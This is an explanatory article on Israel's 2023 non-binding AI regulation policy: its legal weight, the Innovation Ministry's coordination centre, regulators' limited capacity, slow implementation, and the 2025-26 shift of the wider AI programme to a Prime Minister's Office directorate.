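Ofir Akunis endorsed the final text on 13 December 2023, and IAPP treats it as Israel's official AI policy from that day. The Innovation Ministry announced it on 17 December, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute. In the announcement that Hayadan carried, Akunis said he would now seek a government resolution in which the cabinet would adopt the policy and guide regulators to follow it.

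In Decision 1161 of 22 December, the cabinet exempted a senior post, the head of an AI division, from the usual civil-service tender. The Israel Tech Policy Institute took the exemption as a sign of the post's seniority and noted that it also allowed a political appointment. The cabinet had still not approved the AI policy when the institute wrote its review.

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported the same, after audit work that ended in March 2024. The auditors urged the two ministries to update the principles and bring them to the cabinet. No record of a cabinet resolution adopting them has come to light. The government publishes most of its resolutions, so the cabinet probably never passed one.

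The resolution mattered because Akunis ran only one ministry, and the regulators of banks, medicine and transport did not answer to him. The cabinet can instruct other ministries, but its resolution might not have settled the matter for banks, because the Bank of Israel, which supervises them, is independent by law.

### How much legal force it has

The policy has less legal force than three other documents that an Israeli company or regulator might consult:

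| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Knesset | Everyone it covers | The 1981 privacy law |
| Government resolution | The cabinet | The ministries it instructs | Resolution 173 |
| Justice Ministry legal opinion | The ministry's lawyers | No company or court, but it carries weight within government | The December 2022 opinion on machine learning and copyright |
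| 2023 policy | The Innovation Ministry, with the Justice Ministry | Nobody | |

The copyright opinion does not bind companies either. The ministry's lawyers concluded that existing law, mainly its fair-use exception, generally allows developers to train models on protected works. A court could disagree, but a developer can at least cite the opinion as the government lawyers' interpretation of existing law.

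The policy's ethical principles are points to consider when people develop AI, use it or write rules for it. In the English summary, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology writes that the principles do not bind regulators or organisations and are not a tool for legal interpretation. A rejected borrower therefore cannot sue a bank for ignoring the transparency principle, and the ministries did not intend judges to use that principle to interpret banking law. A judge might still treat the principles as some evidence of careful practice, since the disclaimer does not bind courts either, although the drafters advised against using them that way.

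The disclaimer covers only the ethical principles. The ministry calls the whole policy "guidelines and instructions for sectoral regulators", which sounds stronger. However, it cites no power to give such instructions, and the cabinet resolution that might have backed them is missing.

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, labels the document as "enacted by the government of Israel" on 18 December 2023. The Knesset never voted on the policy, though most readers would take "enacted" to mean that a legislature had passed it as law. The archive also gives 18 December as the date of the proposal, although the draft came out more than a year earlier. It may use the same label for statutes and policy papers. Anyone relying on that label to count AI laws by country would wrongly include Israel's policy.

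### What still binds companies

Companies that use AI are still subject to the same laws as everyone else. The ministry's summary lists contract, tort, consumer-protection and privacy law, along with sector rules for medical diagnosis, medicines, vehicle safety, banking and insurance. If a clinic's software misses a tumour, for example, the patient can sue for negligence whether or not the clinic followed the ethical principles.

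Exporters also face foreign law. The European Union's AI Act applies to suppliers outside the EU whose systems serve the European market, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Israel Innovation Authority, 2025). IAPP expected contracts with foreign customers to be the main reason Israeli companies adopt responsible practices, and the government's policy to have only a marginal effect. This seems plausible for companies that sell abroad. Foreign laws and contracts do not help with systems sold only in Israel, which were the Israel Democracy Institute's main worry in its case for legislation.

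In September 2024 Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention may eventually add binding obligations, but Israel must ratify it first. The Israel Innovation Authority says the convention's binding principles apply to AI in the public sector, which the 2023 policy does not cover.

### What a bank regulator could do with it

Suppose the Supervisor of Banks at the Bank of Israel learns that several banks use neural networks to decide on loans without giving rejected customers reasons. The policy advises the supervisor to map these uses and their risks. The supervisor could also ask the coordination centre for help, raise the problem with other regulators, encourage a bank to try out explanations for customers, or publish voluntary guidance.

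The supervisor could have done all of this without the policy. The policy adds advice, a common vocabulary and, if the centre has the staff, expert help, but no new powers. The supervisor could not use the policy alone to fine a bank for breaching the transparency principle, order it to switch off its model, give customers a right to reasons or exempt a bank from an existing rule. Each of these needs authority from banking law or new legislation.

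If the supervisor used existing powers to require explanations, banks would have to comply because of those powers. The policy would guide the supervisor to show a concrete need first, then compare foreign rules, weigh the risk to borrowers against the benefits of the software, and consult the banks and others affected. The centre might object if the supervisor skipped these steps, but it could not veto the rule. A bank could challenge the rule on ordinary legal grounds, though the policy would probably be little help because it does not bind the supervisor.

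The supervisor could also decide to do nothing. The policy lets each regulator judge whether its field needs rules, so rejected borrowers could not use the policy to force a decision.

### The coordination centre and its committee

IAPP describes the policy's structure as three layers, with the existing regulators at the base, the coordination centre in the middle and a steering committee at the top. Only the regulators can make or enforce rules, so the layers are not a chain of command.

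The cabinet had already ordered the creation of the centre in Resolution 173, and the policy sets out its work. Its staff would help regulators decide whether they need AI rules and draft any they need. They would try to prevent overlaps between regulators, lead work that crosses sectors, keep the policy up to date and monitor how the government carries it out. They would also represent Israel in international talks on AI rules, publish tools for responsible AI and run consultation forums. The ministries wanted the centre to have civil servants with backgrounds in technology, law, regulation and international relations, and a large enough budget to do this work.

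The Innovation Ministry's director general chairs the steering committee. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute, the other members are the centre's director, the deputy attorney general for economic law, the Finance Ministry's budget commissioner and the heads of agencies such as the Privacy Protection Authority.

The committee has a purely advisory role. According to the announcement in Hayadan, it recommends a national AI strategy to the innovation minister, considers from time to time whether the policy needs to change, and advises on the centre's annual work plan. Having the budget commissioner as a member could help the centre get money, but the Privacy Protection Authority is the only member whose main job is to supervise how organisations treat the public. The policy depends on the cooperation of the banking, insurance and health regulators, but they have no seats and would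 have to raise their views in the separate regulators' forum.

### Whether regulators can do the work

IAPP thought that the regulators, except perhaps the Privacy Protection Authority, might lack the expertise to write guidance on AI for their own fields, let alone enforce it. Both they and the centre would need more money at a time when Israel was at war and budgets were tight. Some regulators might avoid enforcement altogether because no statute gave them specific authority over AI.

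The policy also sets few concrete tasks. *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence* (Goldschmidt, 2024), written for the Knesset's research centre, compared Israel's approach with those of six other countries. South Korea's strategy listed 100 tasks and the ministries responsible for them in an appendix, and some American executive orders set deadlines. Israel had defined relatively few tasks, and much of its strategy only stated a general direction. Goldschmidt also knew of no Israeli equivalent to the national bodies on data and AI ethics in Germany, the United Kingdom and Singapore. But he thought a small country with fewer government bodies might find it easier to coordinate them.

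The main argument for flexibility is the risk of committing too early. IAPP explained that a rigid Israeli law could fall out of step with foreign rules and leave companies to comply with both. High-tech provides 18% of Israel's GDP and half of its exports, so a mistake could be expensive. Later events in the United States support this argument. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI took a sectoral approach like Israel's, and his successor revoked it on taking office. An Israeli statute modelled closely on that order could have looked out of date within about 15 months.

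But this is an argument against detailed legislation and does not address the complaint about regulators. Regulators would need skills and money under a statute too, perhaps more of both. Their lack of authority results more directly from relying on guidance, because a short law could have given them specific powers over AI while leaving the details to them. The Israel Tech Policy Institute accepted a flexible framework for a period of rapid change, provided the government funded it, but did not think it should be the long-term approach.

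### Slow progress in 2024 and 2025

The Innovation Ministry founded the centre in early 2024. When the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its review, the ministry had barely begun to staff it and the government had not yet allocated the necessary funding.

The State Comptroller of Israel commended the ministry for establishing the centre and involving other bodies in the work on regulatory principles. But it warned that the absence of AI regulation created risks and that Israel was behind the European Union, which had already passed its law. The Comptroller somewhat understated the existing law that applies to AI, but was right that the government had neither approved the policy nor written its principles into rules. It asked the ministries to consider both a European-style law and sectoral regulation based on concrete risks.

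The ministry's replies appear in the State Comptroller's full report in Hebrew. In March 2024 the ministry said it was working only on the subjects the cabinet had given it, including ethics, regulation and international cooperation, and that any body in charge of AI would need resources to match. In August, eight months after the cabinet had made it possible to appoint a head for the ministry's AI division, the ministry said it had set up the division and was still recruiting skilled staff.

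A larger budget alone might not have solved the problem. By the end of 2023 the government had committed only about 40% of the NIS 550 million it had approved for the first phase of the wider AI programme. The Finance Ministry's budget department told the auditors that the difficulty was the pace of execution, not the size of the budget.

The policy was still the government's declared approach in April 2025, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's report on the national programme, which restated the preference for sectoral rules. But the authority also reported that the centre needed more staff with relevant expertise. It described mapping AI uses as a future task, although the policy had asked regulators to begin immediately. One of the policy's main aims was to give the market certainty, and the authority still listed the lack of a regulatory framework that does so among Israel's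 challenges.

It is less clear whether the regulators' forum already existed. The English report says the government will establish it, while a passage in the Hebrew version mentions its existing activity. The forum had therefore probably held some meetings, perhaps without the formal structure that the policy proposed.

The government had made more progress abroad. The Innovation Ministry led Israel's signing of the Council of Europe convention, and the Hebrew version describes quarterly meetings at which ministries coordinate their positions for international forums. This work relied on officials who were doing it before the policy came out, so it needed less new capacity than helping dozens of regulators at home.

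The report also gave a more detailed plan for the regulatory experiments that the policy supported. Officials would choose a specific problem, such as testing driverless public transport, identify the rules in the way, and decide whether those rules could be safely relaxed. The experiment would run for about two years. The Israel Innovation Authority contrasted this with the sandboxes in the European AI Act, which it described as final testing for nearly finished products. The Israeli version would start earlier, during research and development, so that regulators could learn about a technology before writing rules for it.

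### The Prime Minister's Office takes over the wider programme

On 21 September 2025 the cabinet created a national AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office through Resolution 3375, which adopted the main recommendations of a committee on accelerating AI led by Jacob Nagel. The directorate coordinates and guides the government's AI work, and its head reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective*. The directorate's 2026 budget was NIS 120 million.

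The cabinet approved the directorate's preliminary work plan in May 2026 (J-Wire, *Israel launches new AI strategy*, 2026). On 16 June it approved a full national programme, which the directorate had led under Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general. *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (Israel National News, 2026) lists eight main provisions, covering computing power, a quantum computer, international partnerships, training, the labour market, a national AI institute, cyber and robotics, and public services. The programme includes work against deepfakes, but none of the eight provisions concerns regulating companies that use AI or mentions the 2023 policy. The full resolution may contain more.

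Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly launched the programme in August, as Israel National News reported in *Netanyahu launches national AI program* (2026). That month, The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented* raised doubts about the budget and infrastructure. On 9 November, NEWSru.co.il reported the creation of the national AI institute under the directorate. The institute's job under the June programme is to connect government, universities, industry and investors, so it is not a regulator.

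The 2023 policy appears to remain in place as guidance. There is no known decision to withdraw or replace it, and the programme's published provisions do not contradict it. It is less clear who now leads on regulation. The cabinet gave that job to the innovation minister in Resolution 212, and no amendment is known to have changed this, despite the proposal to move the coordination centre to the Prime Minister's Office. Formally, a regulator wanting advice on AI rules should still go to the Innovation Ministry. But the directorate has a broad mandate to guide the government's AI work and could use it to lead on regulation too.
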